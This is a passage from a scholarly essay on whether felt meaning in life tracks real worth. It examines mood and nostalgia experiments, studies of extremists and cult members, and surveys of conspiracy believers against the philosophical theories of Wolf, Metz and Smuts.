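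Ratner and colleagues caution that one unsuccessful replication does not disprove an effect. Combining their results with the four original ones gave a positive average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, but the old and new results differed so much that this average describes neither. The replications deserve more weight because they had 769 participants in total, compared with 443 in the original experiments.

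King and Hicks also cite an experiment that varied how easy the questionnaire's font was to read, though they describe it as an effect of font size. The experimenters asked 103 adults about meaning in life, using one of four fonts for each person, and people with an easily readable font reported more meaning than those with a difficult one. The experimenters' analysis suggested that easy reading had put people in a better mood. If the effect is real, a more readable font can raise reported meaning without changing anyone's life. But there were only about 26 people for each font, and after the failure with the trees it would be unwise to rely on a single experiment of that size.

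### Nostalgia

In experiments on nostalgia, researchers usually ask one group to recall a nostalgic event and another to recall an ordinary one. Both groups then write about the memory for a few minutes. *The past makes the present meaningful* (2011) reported that nostalgia raised felt meaning, apparently because it made people feel more connected to others. Hepper, Sedikides and colleagues (2024), in *Pancultural Nostalgia in Action*, found the same benefit among 2,606 young adults in 28 countries and Hong Kong. In less developed countries, recalling an ordinary event provided some of the benefits too, so nostalgia made less difference there.

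Other results are less consistent. In an experiment with 640 students at the University of British Columbia, nostalgia improved mood by 0.37 standard deviations, but felt meaning rose by only 0.09, which could easily have been due to chance. In a second experiment, with 1,007 students and a different measure, nostalgia did increase coherence, purpose and mattering.

*Virtual-reality induced nostalgia* (Yılmaz-Özdemir, Wildschut and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual writing task with a new one in which people wore a headset and described a memory while looking around a virtual playground or a room decorated for Christmas. In the first experiment, with 167 people, those who wrote about a nostalgic memory averaged 4.96 out of 6 for meaning, while those who wrote about an ordinary one averaged 4.11. With the headset, the averages were almost equal, at 4.35 and 4.28.

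Their second experiment followed 248 people for 20 minutes and gave them puzzles between measurements. Nostalgia had no clear effect on meaning overall, but it raised a combined score for meaning, good mood, self-esteem and other benefits. That advantage shrank steadily and was no longer significant at the last measurement.

The wording of the questions is another reason for caution. Participants completed the sentence "Thinking about this event makes me feel …" with phrases such as "life is meaningful". Someone can agree that a memory of her wedding makes life feel meaningful without changing her opinion of her life as a whole. The wording also makes the researchers' hypothesis fairly easy to guess.

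Even a large and lasting effect of nostalgia on felt meaning would not show that people had become mistaken about their lives. A woman who remembers the friends she helped through university may be noticing something true about her life that she had overlooked. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, George Bailey's felt meaning rises because an angel shows him what he has done, and on Smuts's theory it also becomes more accurate. But nostalgic memories tend to be rosy, so they may also lead people to exaggerate how meaningful their lives are. An experimenter who does not know what happened in the participants' pasts cannot tell which effect is stronger.

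### Five days of diaries

Mood also matters outside the laboratory. King and colleagues asked 86 students to record their mood twice a day for five days and to rate each evening how meaningful that day had been. They also listed what they had been doing and thinking about, and two assistants judged whether each item was relevant to goals the students had named in advance.

Students found days more meaningful when their mood was better, but not when they had worked on their goals, though thinking about their goals made a small difference. About two weeks after the diary period, they rated the meaning of their lives in general. These ratings correlated at .54 with their average good mood during the diary period, but at only .34 with the average meaning they had reported each evening. When the researchers analyzed all the measures together, only good mood still clearly predicted the general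 ratings.

The original questions were about life in general, although King and Hicks, in their later review, describe the final ratings as the students' memories of how meaningful that week had been. The finding therefore concerns how people judge their lives as a whole, and it suggests that they do not simply add up their meaningful days.

Part of the difference between .54 and .34 may be due to the method. The students reported their mood ten times, using 13 adjectives, but rated meaning only five times, using four statements. Average mood was probably the more precise measure, and a more precise measure tends to correlate more strongly with anything it is related to. A list of tasks and thoughts is also a crude guide to how much someone has done for a goal. Even so, the students' mood over the five days predicted how meaningful they called their lives better than their ratings of how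 meaningful those days were.

King and Hicks report that people with strong religious faith or close relationships tend to find their lives meaningful whatever their mood, while people without them find their lives meaningful mainly when they feel good. For example, a lonely man with no religion might call his life meaningful when he is cheerful but not when he is gloomy, while his devout neighbour might call his own life meaningful in either mood.

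### Is mood an error or a source of meaning?

These results could mean that scores for meaning can easily change without any change in the life being rated. Some of the students who only imagined rescuing a child rated their lives higher. The effect of the warning supports this interpretation, since people seem to have discounted their mood once they had a reason to distrust it. If so, the cheerful story may have changed the students' answers more than their experience of their lives, like the telephone interviews that produced higher well-being scores than online ones.

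King and Hicks think a good mood is a real source of felt meaning. They cite an experiment in which researchers told some people to answer carefully and others quickly. If people used their mood only as a shortcut, careful thought should have weakened the link between mood and meaning, but it strengthened it. In another study, people ranked 12 sources of meaning in their own lives, and happiness came second, after family. Awe lowers felt meaning by making people feel small, but also raises it by making them feel good.

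King and colleagues also tested whether a good mood makes everything seem meaningful. They gave 99 students a passage from a book by the Dalai Lama or by one of two popular spiritual writers. They asked half to read it and think about their own lives, and the others to count every letter "e", starting from the bottom of the page so that the content would not distract them. Students in a better mood found the reading more meaningful, but the counting less meaningful, than other students did. The researchers suggest that a good mood makes people more sensitive to meaning where it exists.

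This experiment is not enough to establish that, although the result would be important to an objectivist because it would make a cheerful person a better judge of what is worth doing. The researchers chose the passages because they expected students to find them meaningful, and had no separate evidence that the passages were profound. A good mood may simply make people more responsive to writing that sounds profound. The result also rests on the moods students arrived in. The researchers tried to change those moods but failed, possibly because the room had no air conditioning during a heat wave.

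The two interpretations conflict less than they seem to. If a good mood makes life feel more meaningful, a cheerful person who gives a high score is describing her experience correctly, and King and Hicks are right to count mood as a source of felt meaning. But the more felt meaning depends on mood, the less we can infer from it about the rest of her life, so this defense of the questionnaire as a measure of felt meaning also makes felt meaning a weaker guide to whether her life is meaningful.

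King and colleagues note that outside observers may have the same problem. Someone rating another person's life might judge it mainly by that person's happiness, or be influenced by their own good mood. Informants' opinions would then contain some of the same error as self-reports, which is another reason to ask them about facts.

### Felt meaning as part of happiness

The philosophical account in Kauppinen's *Meaning and Happiness* (2014) fits these findings well. He argues that happiness is a broad emotional condition and that felt meaning is one part of it. He thinks that finding one's life meaningful is mainly a matter of feeling pride in what one has done, fulfillment in what one is doing and confidence about where one's life is going. These feelings may spread into a general mood of optimism and energy, and he suggests that people sometimes mean only this mood when they talk about a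 sense of purpose.

If he is right that felt meaning is part of happiness, it is not surprising that cheering people up raises their meaning scores. Psychologists who contrast happiness with felt meaning would then be comparing happiness with a part of itself.

Kauppinen holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that pride, fulfillment and confidence would be *fitting*, and that other people could fittingly admire it. He gives the example of someone who spends his life filling in timesheets that will be shredded unread. This work gives the man's life very little meaning, however much he enjoys it or believes in it. Unlike Wolf, Kauppinen thinks a life can also be meaningful without these feelings, because they can be fitting for someone who does not have them.

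His account also explains what could be wrong with felt meaning that comes from a story. To feel proud of something is to see it as valuable and as one's own doing. If a student feels proud after imagining that she saved a child, her pride is misplaced because she did not save one. If the story merely makes her cheerful, it is harder to say she is mistaken, since a cheerful mood need not be about anything. She is mistaken only if she takes the mood as evidence about her life. She gets the same score on the questionnaire in either case.

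Subjectivists can accept much of this. Frankfurt would say that three minutes of writing did not change what the student loves, so her life is no more meaningful than before. The main exception is Hauskeller, on whose view her life did become more meaningful for a short time if the story really changed how she experienced it.

### Minutes and decades

None of these experiments shows that someone could misjudge a whole life for years. Researchers typically measured felt meaning right after the story, the photographs or the memory, and in the one experiment that followed people for longer, the benefits of nostalgia faded within 20 minutes. The changes were mostly small.

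King and colleagues looked for longer effects in 266 adults, most of whom had been through a major change such as a divorce or the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. Mood and felt meaning were strongly correlated at the start (r = .80). But among the 145 who answered again two years later, those who had begun in a better mood had not gained more felt meaning, and those who had begun with more felt meaning had not become happier. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that mood affects felt meaning mainly while the mood lasts.

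Some people, however, are in a good mood for most of their lives. In a survey of 568 students by the same researchers, extraversion, a lasting tendency to be sociable, active and cheerful, was the strongest predictor of felt meaning (a correlation of .62). How much the students valued their goals, and how clear and successful those goals were, predicted it less strongly (.36). An extravert might therefore find her life meaningful for decades partly because of her temperament. She could still be right, since extraverts may also make more friends and take part in more worthwhile activities. The survey did not measure what the students had done for anyone else.

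A mood that comes from a story cannot last a lifetime, as a temperament can. Felt meaning can stay badly misplaced for years only if something sustains it, as Onoda's orders and the company of his comrades apparently did, and as commitment to a movement might.

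## Field studies of extremists and members of cults

A political or religious movement can give people goals, comrades and praise for decades. Movements are therefore a good place to look for people whose sense of meaning stays high for years while they do serious harm. Psychologists have mostly studied why people join such movements and why some members turn to violence, and much less how meaningful members' lives feel afterwards.

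### Need, narrative and network

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain violent extremism with *significance quest theory*. They assume that everyone needs to matter and to have other people's respect. "Significance" here is broader than the facet of felt meaning with the same name, because it also covers esteem and status.

According to the theory, a man who loses his job and his marriage in the same year feels that he no longer counts for anything and wants to count again. He might feel the same need if someone humiliated his nation or his religion, or if he was very ambitious and had lost nothing. If the need becomes strong enough, it overrides the needs that usually hold him back, such as staying safe and out of prison. He is then ready for an extreme commitment, which could be peaceful.

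The direction he takes depends on the *narrative* he accepts. If he believes that foreigners are destroying his country and that whoever fights them is a hero, violence becomes a way to matter. Having to overcome his horror of killing can add to the appeal, because doing so shows how committed he is. His *network* of friends and comrades then confirms the story. In *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, Kruglanski writes that trusted others validate the narrative and "bestow significance" on people who act on it.

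If the theory is right, the man's sense of mattering could be entirely misplaced, because his comrades honour him for following the narrative whether or not it is true.

### A database of American offenders

*Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016) tested the theory on 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States. They had committed crimes for a cause, usually far-left, far-right or radical Islamic, or had links to an organization involved in such crimes. About 62% had been violent, while others had, for example, laundered money or evaded taxes. The researchers searched court documents and press reports for signs that each person had lost significance, such as unemployment or trouble in relationships.

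Economic failure predicted violence. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, offenders with the worst economic record had 2.8 times the odds of violence of those with the best. If half of those with the best record were violent, about 74% of those with the worst would be. Offenders who had trouble with both romantic partners and friends had 3.5 times the odds of violence of those who had neither problem. But expulsion from a group and loss of social standing did not predict violence, although the theory implies they should.

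The odds of violence were less than half as high for offenders whose radical friends kept to legal or nonviolent activity as for those with violent friends.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the sample suggests. Data on employment were missing for 57% of the offenders and data on romantic troubles for 76%, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They got the same pattern when they assumed that offenders with missing data had no problem. But reporters probably look harder for a failed marriage in a murderer's life than in a tax evader's, which could produce the same pattern. The database also contains no ordinary citizens, so it cannot show that extremists have had more setbacks than other people. Of the offenders whose employment was known, only 12% were out of work.

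### Surveys of militants

Other researchers have directly questioned imprisoned Islamic militants in the Philippines and former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. In these studies, cited by Jasko and colleagues, those who felt more shame and humiliation tended to hold more extreme views.

Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,308 people in Sri Lanka, Morocco and Indonesia for *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*. Some belonged to known extremist organizations, and some lived in a place where terrorists recruited heavily. The link between wanting significance and supporting political violence was stronger in these radical settings than elsewhere, especially when people wanted significance for their group and not just for themselves.

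These surveys are reasonable evidence that a sense of humiliation correlates with support for violence among people close to a violent movement. They are weaker evidence about why people join, because a movement may teach its members to feel humiliated.

### Do they find what they were looking for?

Someone can join a movement to gain significance and never feel significant. To show that self-reports can miss something important, we need members who do feel significant, and there is much less direct evidence that they do. Firdiani and colleagues, in a review also called *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, note that most studies have examined experiences that make people lose significance. The surveys in Sri Lanka, Morocco and Indonesia measured support for violence as the outcome, rather than felt meaning.

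Jasko and colleagues quote Anders Breivik, the far-right extremist who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011. He wrote that he had never felt he had done anything "more meaningful than what I am doing now". The sentence comes from the manifesto he sent out shortly before the attacks, so it describes his preparations for them. He was also writing to win followers and may have exaggerated.

Surveys of the general public provide a better argument. Most people say that their lives are meaningful, and King and Hicks suggest that finding life meaningful may be people's default state. It would be surprising if people with an all-consuming mission were a rare exception. Some extremists therefore very probably feel that their lives are meaningful while they do terrible things, which is enough to show that a life can feel meaningful without being worthwhile, even outside the laboratory. It does not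 show that the movement gave them this feeling. Testing that would require measuring members' felt meaning before and after they joined, and comparing them with similar people who did not join.

### Members of the Unification Church

Research on new religious movements comes closer to that comparison, although most of it measures general well-being. The best-known studies concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954. Its members were long called "Moonies", but Barker notes in *The Unification Church* that people now consider the term disrespectful.

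Galanter and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, gave 237 members a 216-item questionnaire. The members scored below people of the same age and sex on psychological well-being, but they remembered being more distressed before they converted. In *"Moonies" Get Married* (1986), Galanter followed up 305 members who had been engaged for a long time. Three years later, 95% were still active and 85% had married the partner Moon chose for them. Their well-being was still below that of the general population.

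The studies appear to show that membership made unhappy people less unhappy, but Langone (1993), a critic of cults, doubts in *Research on Destructive Cults* that they establish even this. He quotes an objection that Galanter's evidence of improvement came from comparing the 237 established members with only nine people who had just joined. He adds that the studies depended on the church's cooperation, so members may have wanted to make the church look good. That motive could explain why they reported an improvement, but not why they scored below average.

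*Joining and leaving a new religious movement* (Buxant and Saroglou, 2007) reports that 113 members of various religious groups in Belgium scored about the same as the general population on a scale of present well-being, averaging 115 compared with 114.

None of these scores measures felt meaning directly. A missionary who sleeps badly and misses her family might have low well-being and still find her life very meaningful. Buxant and Saroglou cite one study (Doktor, 1994) in which current members reported increased meaning in life, but one study is not enough to show that religious movements generally have this effect.

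There is better evidence that people join in search of something like meaning, though the sample is tiny. Buxant and Saroglou interviewed 20 former members, 14 of whom had joined at about 18 or older. Only five of the 14 said the group's teaching or practice had attracted them. The other nine had been looking for company, answers to their questions or meaning in life.

### Authoritarian messages and felt meaning

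In *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect*, Womick, Eckelkamp and colleagues (2021) did measure felt meaning, but in ordinary people. They studied *right-wing authoritarianism*, a set of attitudes that combines submission to a strong leader, strict conformity to tradition and hostility towards people who depart from it. Someone can hold these attitudes without supporting terrorism or joining any movement, so the results are only indirect evidence about extremism.

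Among 1,053 Americans, authoritarianism had a correlation of .17 with the presence of meaning, so it could account for only about 3% of the differences in people's scores. Its correlation with the sense that one's life matters was slightly higher, at .21. The researchers also varied the order of the questions, and people who answered the authoritarianism items first rated their lives as slightly more meaningful, by 0.15 standard deviations, regardless of how much they agreed with those items. No group began with an unrelated questionnaire, so any questions about values might have had the same effect.

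A second experiment, with 1,904 Americans, had better comparison groups. Some people read part of a speech by Adolf Hitler, Kim Jong Un or the American general George Patton, or a short authoritarian statement the researchers had written. Others read egalitarian passages or a neutral essay about having a philosophy of life. The authoritarian passages put people in a worse mood than the other texts did, and readers liked them less. But after the researchers adjusted for mood, people who had read the authoritarian passages reported more meaning in their own lives than the other readers did. Three other experiments, including a small one in Canada, found the same pattern.

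The main result is adjusted for mood, which makes the speeches' effect on felt meaning look larger than it was. Reading Hitler lowers people's mood, and a lower mood usually goes with lower felt meaning. The adjusted scores estimate how meaningful the readers' lives would have felt if everyone had been in the same mood. Without the adjustment, the gap between readers of authoritarian and egalitarian passages was smaller.

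The experiments indicate that a message can make people feel worse without making their lives feel less meaningful. If a movement's teaching has the same effect, members of the Unification Church could have low well-being and still find their lives very meaningful. *Existential politics* (Womick and King, 2021) describes a related finding from four earlier studies. Distress was associated with lower felt meaning in people low in authoritarianism, but highly authoritarian people were better able to maintain a sense of meaning when distressed. Womick has suggested that radical Islamist beliefs might also make life feel meaningful to people who join extremist groups. This is plausible, but a study of ordinary Americans cannot confirm it.

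### Judging Breivik's life

If Breivik felt exactly what he wrote, he described his fulfillment accurately. Wolf could also accept that he was devoted to his cause and worked for it actively. But she holds that nobody can gain meaning from a project of wholly negative value, and his project was mass murder. On her theory, he was therefore wrong to think that what he was doing was meaningful.

Breivik's attacks took long planning and a great deal of self-discipline. Metz would have counted the same effort towards a meaningful life if Breivik had used it to protect people's ability to choose how to live, but he used it to kill 77 people, permanently taking that ability from them. Metz would presumably say that this reduced the meaning of Breivik's life, and that Breivik's hatred of Muslims reduced it further.

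For Smuts, Breivik's feelings do not affect how much meaning his life has. The deaths, the families' grief and the wickedness of what he did give his life a great deal of negative meaning. Smuts also counts good that people cause by accident. If the Norwegian police improved their procedures because of the attacks and later saved lives, Smuts would have to decide whether Breivik caused any of that good. Smuts could say that the credit belongs to the reformers.

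Subjectivists disagree about whether Breivik's life was meaningful. Frankfurt granted that Hitler's love of Nazism gave Hitler's life meaning from his own point of view, and would have to say the same about Breivik. Hauskeller's view seems to imply that Breivik's life was meaningful if he experienced it that way. But if meaning depends on reaching one's goals, Breivik failed by his own standard, because he believed he was saving Europe from a Muslim takeover and there was no takeover to stop. Onoda may have been mistaken in the same way.

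Suppose that, in the additive model of ordinary judgment, fulfillment adds two points to a life and gross immorality subtracts six. A bored man who has neither helped nor harmed anyone scores 0. If he then finds fulfillment in planning and carrying out a massacre, he scores −4. Other people would judge his life to be much worse than before, but he would rate it as more meaningful on a questionnaire.

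### Loyalty, courage and comrades

Breivik acted alone, but many other extremists have comrades, and some show real courage and loyalty towards them. A member of an armed group might run into a burning house to save a wounded friend. Smuts would count the rescue in the rescuer's favour, unless the friend recovered and went on to kill people. Wolf could also say that the friendship was worth something, because the rescuer loved his friend rather than the cause.

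If so, the man may be partly right that his years in the group were meaningful. The friendship could have been meaningful even if the war was not, but a questionnaire would record one score for both. The friendship might also have made the group more dangerous, since men who trust each other fight better. This makes it harder to judge the lives of ordinary members, but it doesn't make their scores a better guide to the worth of what they did, because a high score could come from the friendship, the killing or both.

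### Whose cult?

Outsiders often call a movement a cult or an extremist group because they dislike it, and they can be wrong. The South African government treated Nelson Mandela's movement as a terrorist organization. Buxant and Saroglou advertised for former members of a cult or "socially contested" religious group. Their volunteers had left groups including Opus Dei, the Mormons and a centre for Vipassana meditation, and many people find much to admire in all three.

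A researcher who wanted examples of felt meaning without worth would therefore have to find out what each group did and what each member did for it, not just give a questionnaire to members of groups with a bad reputation. Worth is easy to judge in the case of a massacre, but much harder in the case of a religious community whose members give up their careers to pray, because whether they are wasting their lives depends partly on whether their religion is true.

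Such groups might also affect meaning even if they do no harm and make their members feel well. *Feeling Good, but Lacking Autonomy* describes 120 members of Belgian movements as less inclined than other people to treat religious questions as open. If they rarely think about whether their beliefs are true, Metz could say that they direct less of their reason at what is fundamental.

### Looking back after leaving

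People who leave a movement can reassess their years in it. For *Unification Church ("Moonie") Dropouts*, Galanter (1983) questioned 66 former members. About a third said they had serious emotional problems after leaving, but an average of 3.8 years later they generally seemed to have settled down. Most still felt some loyalty to the church and its beliefs. According to figures Langone quotes from the research, 89% said they had got something positive out of membership, yet 53% thought current members should leave.

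Buxant and Saroglou asked the 20 former members they studied how they would begin a book about their lives. Seven referred to their time in the group. One would have called the book *Time lost, time stolen*, and another would have started with "Eight years of my life lost in a cult". But when the researchers asked what the experience had given them, 14 mentioned skills or knowledge, such as feeling at ease in public.

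Five of these people left after learning that an important member of the group, such as a senior figure or a parent, had broken its rules, for example by being unfaithful in marriage. This discovery bears on the worth of what they had done. Like the woman in Wolf's example whose lover deceives her, they may have been as devoted as they thought, but the object of their devotion was not what they had believed.

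Former and current members may change their accounts of the past for different reasons. Buxant and Saroglou warn that former members might overlook the benefits of membership to feel better about leaving. In Galanter's research, former members who had been through "deprogramming", an organized and often forcible effort to make them give up their beliefs, were more negative than those who had not. Deprogrammers may have taught them to see their past that way. Langone replies that critics of cults may help people recognize real exploitation, that the people a group has harmed most may be the most likely to seek help, and that those who get no help may stress the positive to save face. Galanter's results fit all of these explanations. Current members have a similar motive to reinterpret the past, because remembering that they were miserable before they joined makes joining look wise.

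Langone also argues that members' happiness cannot be what it seems, because most of them eventually leave and stay away even though leaving is painful. He concludes, "A painful truth is better than a pleasant lie." Wolf would probably agree, but this is a claim about value, not evidence of how members felt. Their leaving doesn't show how they felt either, because people also leave marriages and careers they once found deeply meaningful.

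Leaving such a group can reduce felt meaning for a time. In interviews reported in *Being in-between*, some former cult members said they had at times struggled to see meaning in their lives, and that friends and relatives outside the group helped. *Living Between Two Different Worlds* reports that people who left demanding religious groups alternated between difficulty and well-being before their lives improved. This is some evidence that the groups had been a source of felt meaning, but people who leave often also lose friends and family, which would make life feel less meaningful anyway.

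Researchers could learn more by asking former members how meaningful their lives felt at the time and, separately, how meaningful they now think those years were. Someone who answered "very" and then "not at all" would now consider the earlier feeling misplaced. Someone who answered "not at all" to both might never have felt any meaning, or might misremember how they felt. Interviews during membership would help tell these cases apart.

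The second judgment can be wrong too. One of the Belgian former members wanted to help other people avoid the same kind of influence. On Metz's theory, if this person's years in the group led to useful work of that kind, those years added some meaning to the person's life as a whole, even if they felt like lost time afterwards.

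## Surveys of people who believe conspiracy theories

A person can believe a conspiracy theory without joining a group. They only need to think that powerful people have secretly plotted to do harm and are hiding it. Any large survey of the public therefore includes some believers, which makes them much easier to study than members of cults or armed groups.

*When alienated from society, conspiracy theory belief gives meaning to life* (Schnell, Viviani and colleagues, 2024) describes several good reasons to expect such beliefs to make life feel meaningful. A theory about hidden rulers can make a confusing world fit together. Believers may feel important because they think they know something most people don't, and resisting the plot gives them a cause. They may also find company; *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* mentions interviews in which some believers said conspiracy groups gave them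 a sense of community.

### What draws people to these theories

Researchers have mostly studied why people adopt conspiracy theories, and much less what people get from believing them. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants. People believed more in conspiracies when they had trouble making sense of things (an average correlation of .14), felt insecure or threatened (.16), or had unmet social needs, such as a need to feel valued (.16). Each accounts for only about 2% to 3% of the differences in belief. Experiments that frustrated such needs had effects about half as large.

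The analysis has no figure for meaning in life because too few studies had measured life purpose. Like significance quest theory, it concerns what people lack before they believe, not whether they find it by believing. A lonely man might turn to a conspiracy theory for company and end up lonelier because his friends stop calling. *The concomitants of conspiracy concerns* describes a national survey in which people who saw conspiracies behind events were unhappier and more isolated than others, though a single survey can't show which came first.

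### Alienated believers in Germany

In October 2021, Schnell and colleagues surveyed 974 people who matched the German population in age, gender, education and residence in the former East or West. Participants rated three claims: that someone had developed the coronavirus as a biological weapon and released it, that politicians were using the crisis as a pretext to restrict freedom permanently, and that secret societies were exploiting it to set up an authoritarian world order. They also rated five statements about meaning, including "My life is meaningful" and "My existence enriches the lives of others".

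Overall, belief in the three claims had almost no relationship with meaning scores (a correlation of −.06, which could easily be chance). But people who felt alienated from society scored much lower for meaning (−.48) and believed the claims much more (.53). The researchers therefore compared people who were equally alienated and similar in age, income difficulties, personality and other respects. Among them, stronger believers tended to score higher for meaning, and the difference was larger among the more alienated:

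| Alienation from society | Difference in meaning score for each standard deviation of belief |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| Average | 0.13 |
| High | 0.22 |

Schnell and colleagues explain this as *fluid compensation*: people who lose one source of meaning look for another wherever it is easiest to find. For example, a man who feels he has no place in society may find one in a group that believes society is a fraud.

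This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests. The alienation scale includes the statements "I feel betrayed by those in power" and "I do not trust any information from public institutions". People who think politicians invented a crisis to take away their freedom would probably agree with both. Comparing people with the same alienation score therefore removes part of what believing the theory involves, and the remaining differences in belief are hard to interpret. Because the results come from a single survey, they also don't show whether believing a theory gave alienated people a sense of purpose or whether those who still had a strong one were more inclined to take up a theory.

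Even if believing in conspiracy theories helps, it doesn't make up for the alienation. The researchers estimate that a highly alienated person who believed strongly would score about 0.15 standard deviations lower on meaning than an otherwise similar person who was average in both.

### Measuring belief first and meaning later

In *Paranormal belief and conspiracy theory endorsement*, Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,158 people three times over six months. Paranormal belief and conspiracy belief were closely correlated (.60). Paranormal belief had a weak positive correlation with the presence of meaning six months later (.13), while conspiracy belief had practically none (.03). People who held either kind of belief were more likely than others to be searching for meaning.

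The researchers link the difference to outlook, because paranormal believers tended to be slightly more optimistic and to deal with their problems more actively, whereas conspiracy believers did not. The difference may also arise because the paranormal questionnaire includes traditional religious beliefs, such as "There is a devil", and religious people tend to find their lives meaningful anyway.

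Denovan, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiratorial Beliefs and Well-Being*, seem at first to contradict this. They questioned 615 British adults four times, two months apart, and report that conspiracy belief positively predicted the presence of meaning four months later, with a coefficient of 0.19. But this figure compares people who are equally pessimistic and think equally badly of themselves. Conspiracy believers were more pessimistic and had lower self-esteem (0.28 in each case), and both of these went with less felt meaning (−0.28 and −0.30). Multiplying along each path and adding up the results gives the overall relationship:

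0.19 − (0.28 × 0.28) − (0.28 × 0.30) ≈ 0.03

This matches the correlation in the earlier research. The positive path might mean that the theories give believers a sense of order, which their gloom cancels out. It might also be a product of the statistical model, which splits a near-zero relationship into parts with opposite signs.

Dagnall, Denovan and Drinkwater (2025), in *Examining the degree to which paranormal belief and conspiracy endorsement influence meaning*, sorted 647 people into two groups. About a third were high in paranormal belief, conspiracy belief and schizotypy, a tendency towards odd perceptions, suspicion and disorganized thinking that also occurs in healthy people. This group searched more for meaning but had slightly less of it, mainly because of lower self-esteem. Because the group was high in all three, the results don't show how much of this was related to conspiracy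 belief.

All three studies recruited people through the same survey company, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. Each also measured meaning only once. Denovan and colleagues acknowledge that their design therefore cannot show change within a person. If someone scored high for meaning, the researchers could not tell whether she had scored just as high before she came across the theory.

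### Four years in New Zealand

Researchers who measure both belief and felt meaning repeatedly in the same people can separate two kinds of difference. A *between-person* effect concerns how people differ from one another in general. A *within-person* effect concerns what happens when someone departs from their own usual level. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with scores from 1 to 7:

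| | Usual felt meaning | Usual conspiracy belief | Felt meaning in an unusually good year | Conspiracy belief a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Anna generally finds her life more meaningful than Ben does and believes less in conspiracy theories, so the between-person relationship is negative. But after a year in which either of them finds life more meaningful than usual, that person believes in conspiracy theories more than usual, so the within-person relationship is positive. A researcher who surveyed them only once would see only the negative relationship.

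In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in real data, though on a far smaller scale. They used four yearly surveys from a New Zealand panel, with 55,269 participants in total. The surveys measured felt meaning with two statements from the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, and conspiracy belief with one statement, that the official version of major world events "often hides the truth".

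People who generally found their lives more meaningful believed slightly less in cover-ups. But when a person felt more meaning than usual, their belief in cover-ups tended to be slightly higher than usual a year later. This effect was tiny (0.02, where researchers using this method call 0.03 small) and detectable only in a very large sample. It surprised Albath and colleagues, who have no firm explanation for it.

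The opposite sequence, in which belief rises first and meaning follows, is more important here because we would expect it if conspiracy theories gave people a sense of purpose. Albath and colleagues found no sign of it. When a person's belief rose, their felt meaning a year later was the same as usual (0.00), and their sense of control over their life was slightly lower.

This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that conspiracy beliefs usually make life feel more meaningful. But yearly surveys would miss a lift in someone's spirits that lasted only a month. The estimates are also averages for the whole panel, so they could hide a gain among a small number of alienated people like those in Germany. Researchers could check this by analysing the panel's most alienated members separately.

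On average, people who believe conspiracy theories find their lives about as meaningful as other people do, or slightly less. Believers score higher than nonbelievers among alienated Germans and among Britons with equal self-esteem and pessimism, but only after statistical adjustment. No one has yet observed people's sense of meaning rise after they came to believe.

The near-zero correlations may matter more than the disputed gains if we want to use self-reports to judge lives. Most people say their lives are meaningful, and believing that secret societies are taking over the world hardly changes that. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a high score about whether a person's view of the world is accurate.

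### The bridge

Many conspiracy theories do harm. For example, people who believe them are less willing to accept vaccines. If a believer talked his neighbours out of vaccination, Smuts would count any resulting illness against the meaning in that believer's life. Such cases don't show whether a false belief makes a life less meaningful when it harms nobody.

Suppose Ruth, a retired surveyor, becomes convinced that a railway company covered up its responsibility for a bridge collapse in 1880. She spends fifteen years in archives trying to prove it, and the search gives her life a purpose. The company closed long ago and everyone involved is dead, so her accusation hurts no one. But a flood brought down the bridge, as the official inquiry found, and there was no cover-up.

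The only important difference between Ruth and Joan, another hypothetical surveyor, is that Joan's railway company really did bribe the inquiry, so Joan is right. She does the same work as Ruth and feels the same about it. She never finds the proof, and like Ruth she dies convinced but without having persuaded anyone.

On Wolf's theory, this could make Joan's life more meaningful than Ruth's. If Ruth loved the idea of getting justice for the company's victims, she was devoted to something that did not exist, like the woman whose lover deceives her. She would probably feel she had wasted her time if she learned about the flood. But she may also have loved finding out how Victorian engineers worked, and made friends in the reading room. Those things have value even if there was no crime. The falsehood would then take away only part of the meaning, and how much would depend on what she cared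 about.

Metz would probably see little difference between the two women. The cause of one old accident explains very little about human life, so neither gains much meaning from her subject. He would be more interested in how they reasoned. Ruth reasoned well if she weighed every document carefully and went wrong because a clerk had misdated a letter. Either woman reasoned badly if she dismissed each inconvenient document as a forgery, even though Joan happened to be right. Metz thinks racist beliefs reduce a life's meaning because they degrade people, which a mistake about a flood does not do.

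Smuts would ask what good each woman caused. Neither persuaded anyone, so the truth of Joan's theory seems to add no meaning to her life, unless being right without proof counts as an achievement. If Ruth's index of the archive helps later historians, it adds meaning to her life, even though she made it while investigating a crime that never happened.

The comparison changes if Joan finds and publishes the proof. She has then corrected the historical record, which Ruth could never have done because there was nothing to correct. Wolf and Smuts would both give Joan credit for this, and Metz might give her a little if the case revealed something about how powerful companies escape blame. On all these views, a false theory therefore makes a life less meaningful when it rules out a discovery that a true one would have allowed. Only Wolf's theory gives a clear reason to think the falsehood matters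 even when it doesn't affect what the person achieves.

Even so, Ruth's life may well be more meaningful because of her mistake if she would otherwise have spent those years watching television. She has used her mind, made friends and left behind a useful index. But a friend who showed her the flood records after five years might have done her a favour. She could then have used the same skills to investigate why the bridge was too weak to survive the flood, a question she could have answered.

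### Theories that turn out to be true

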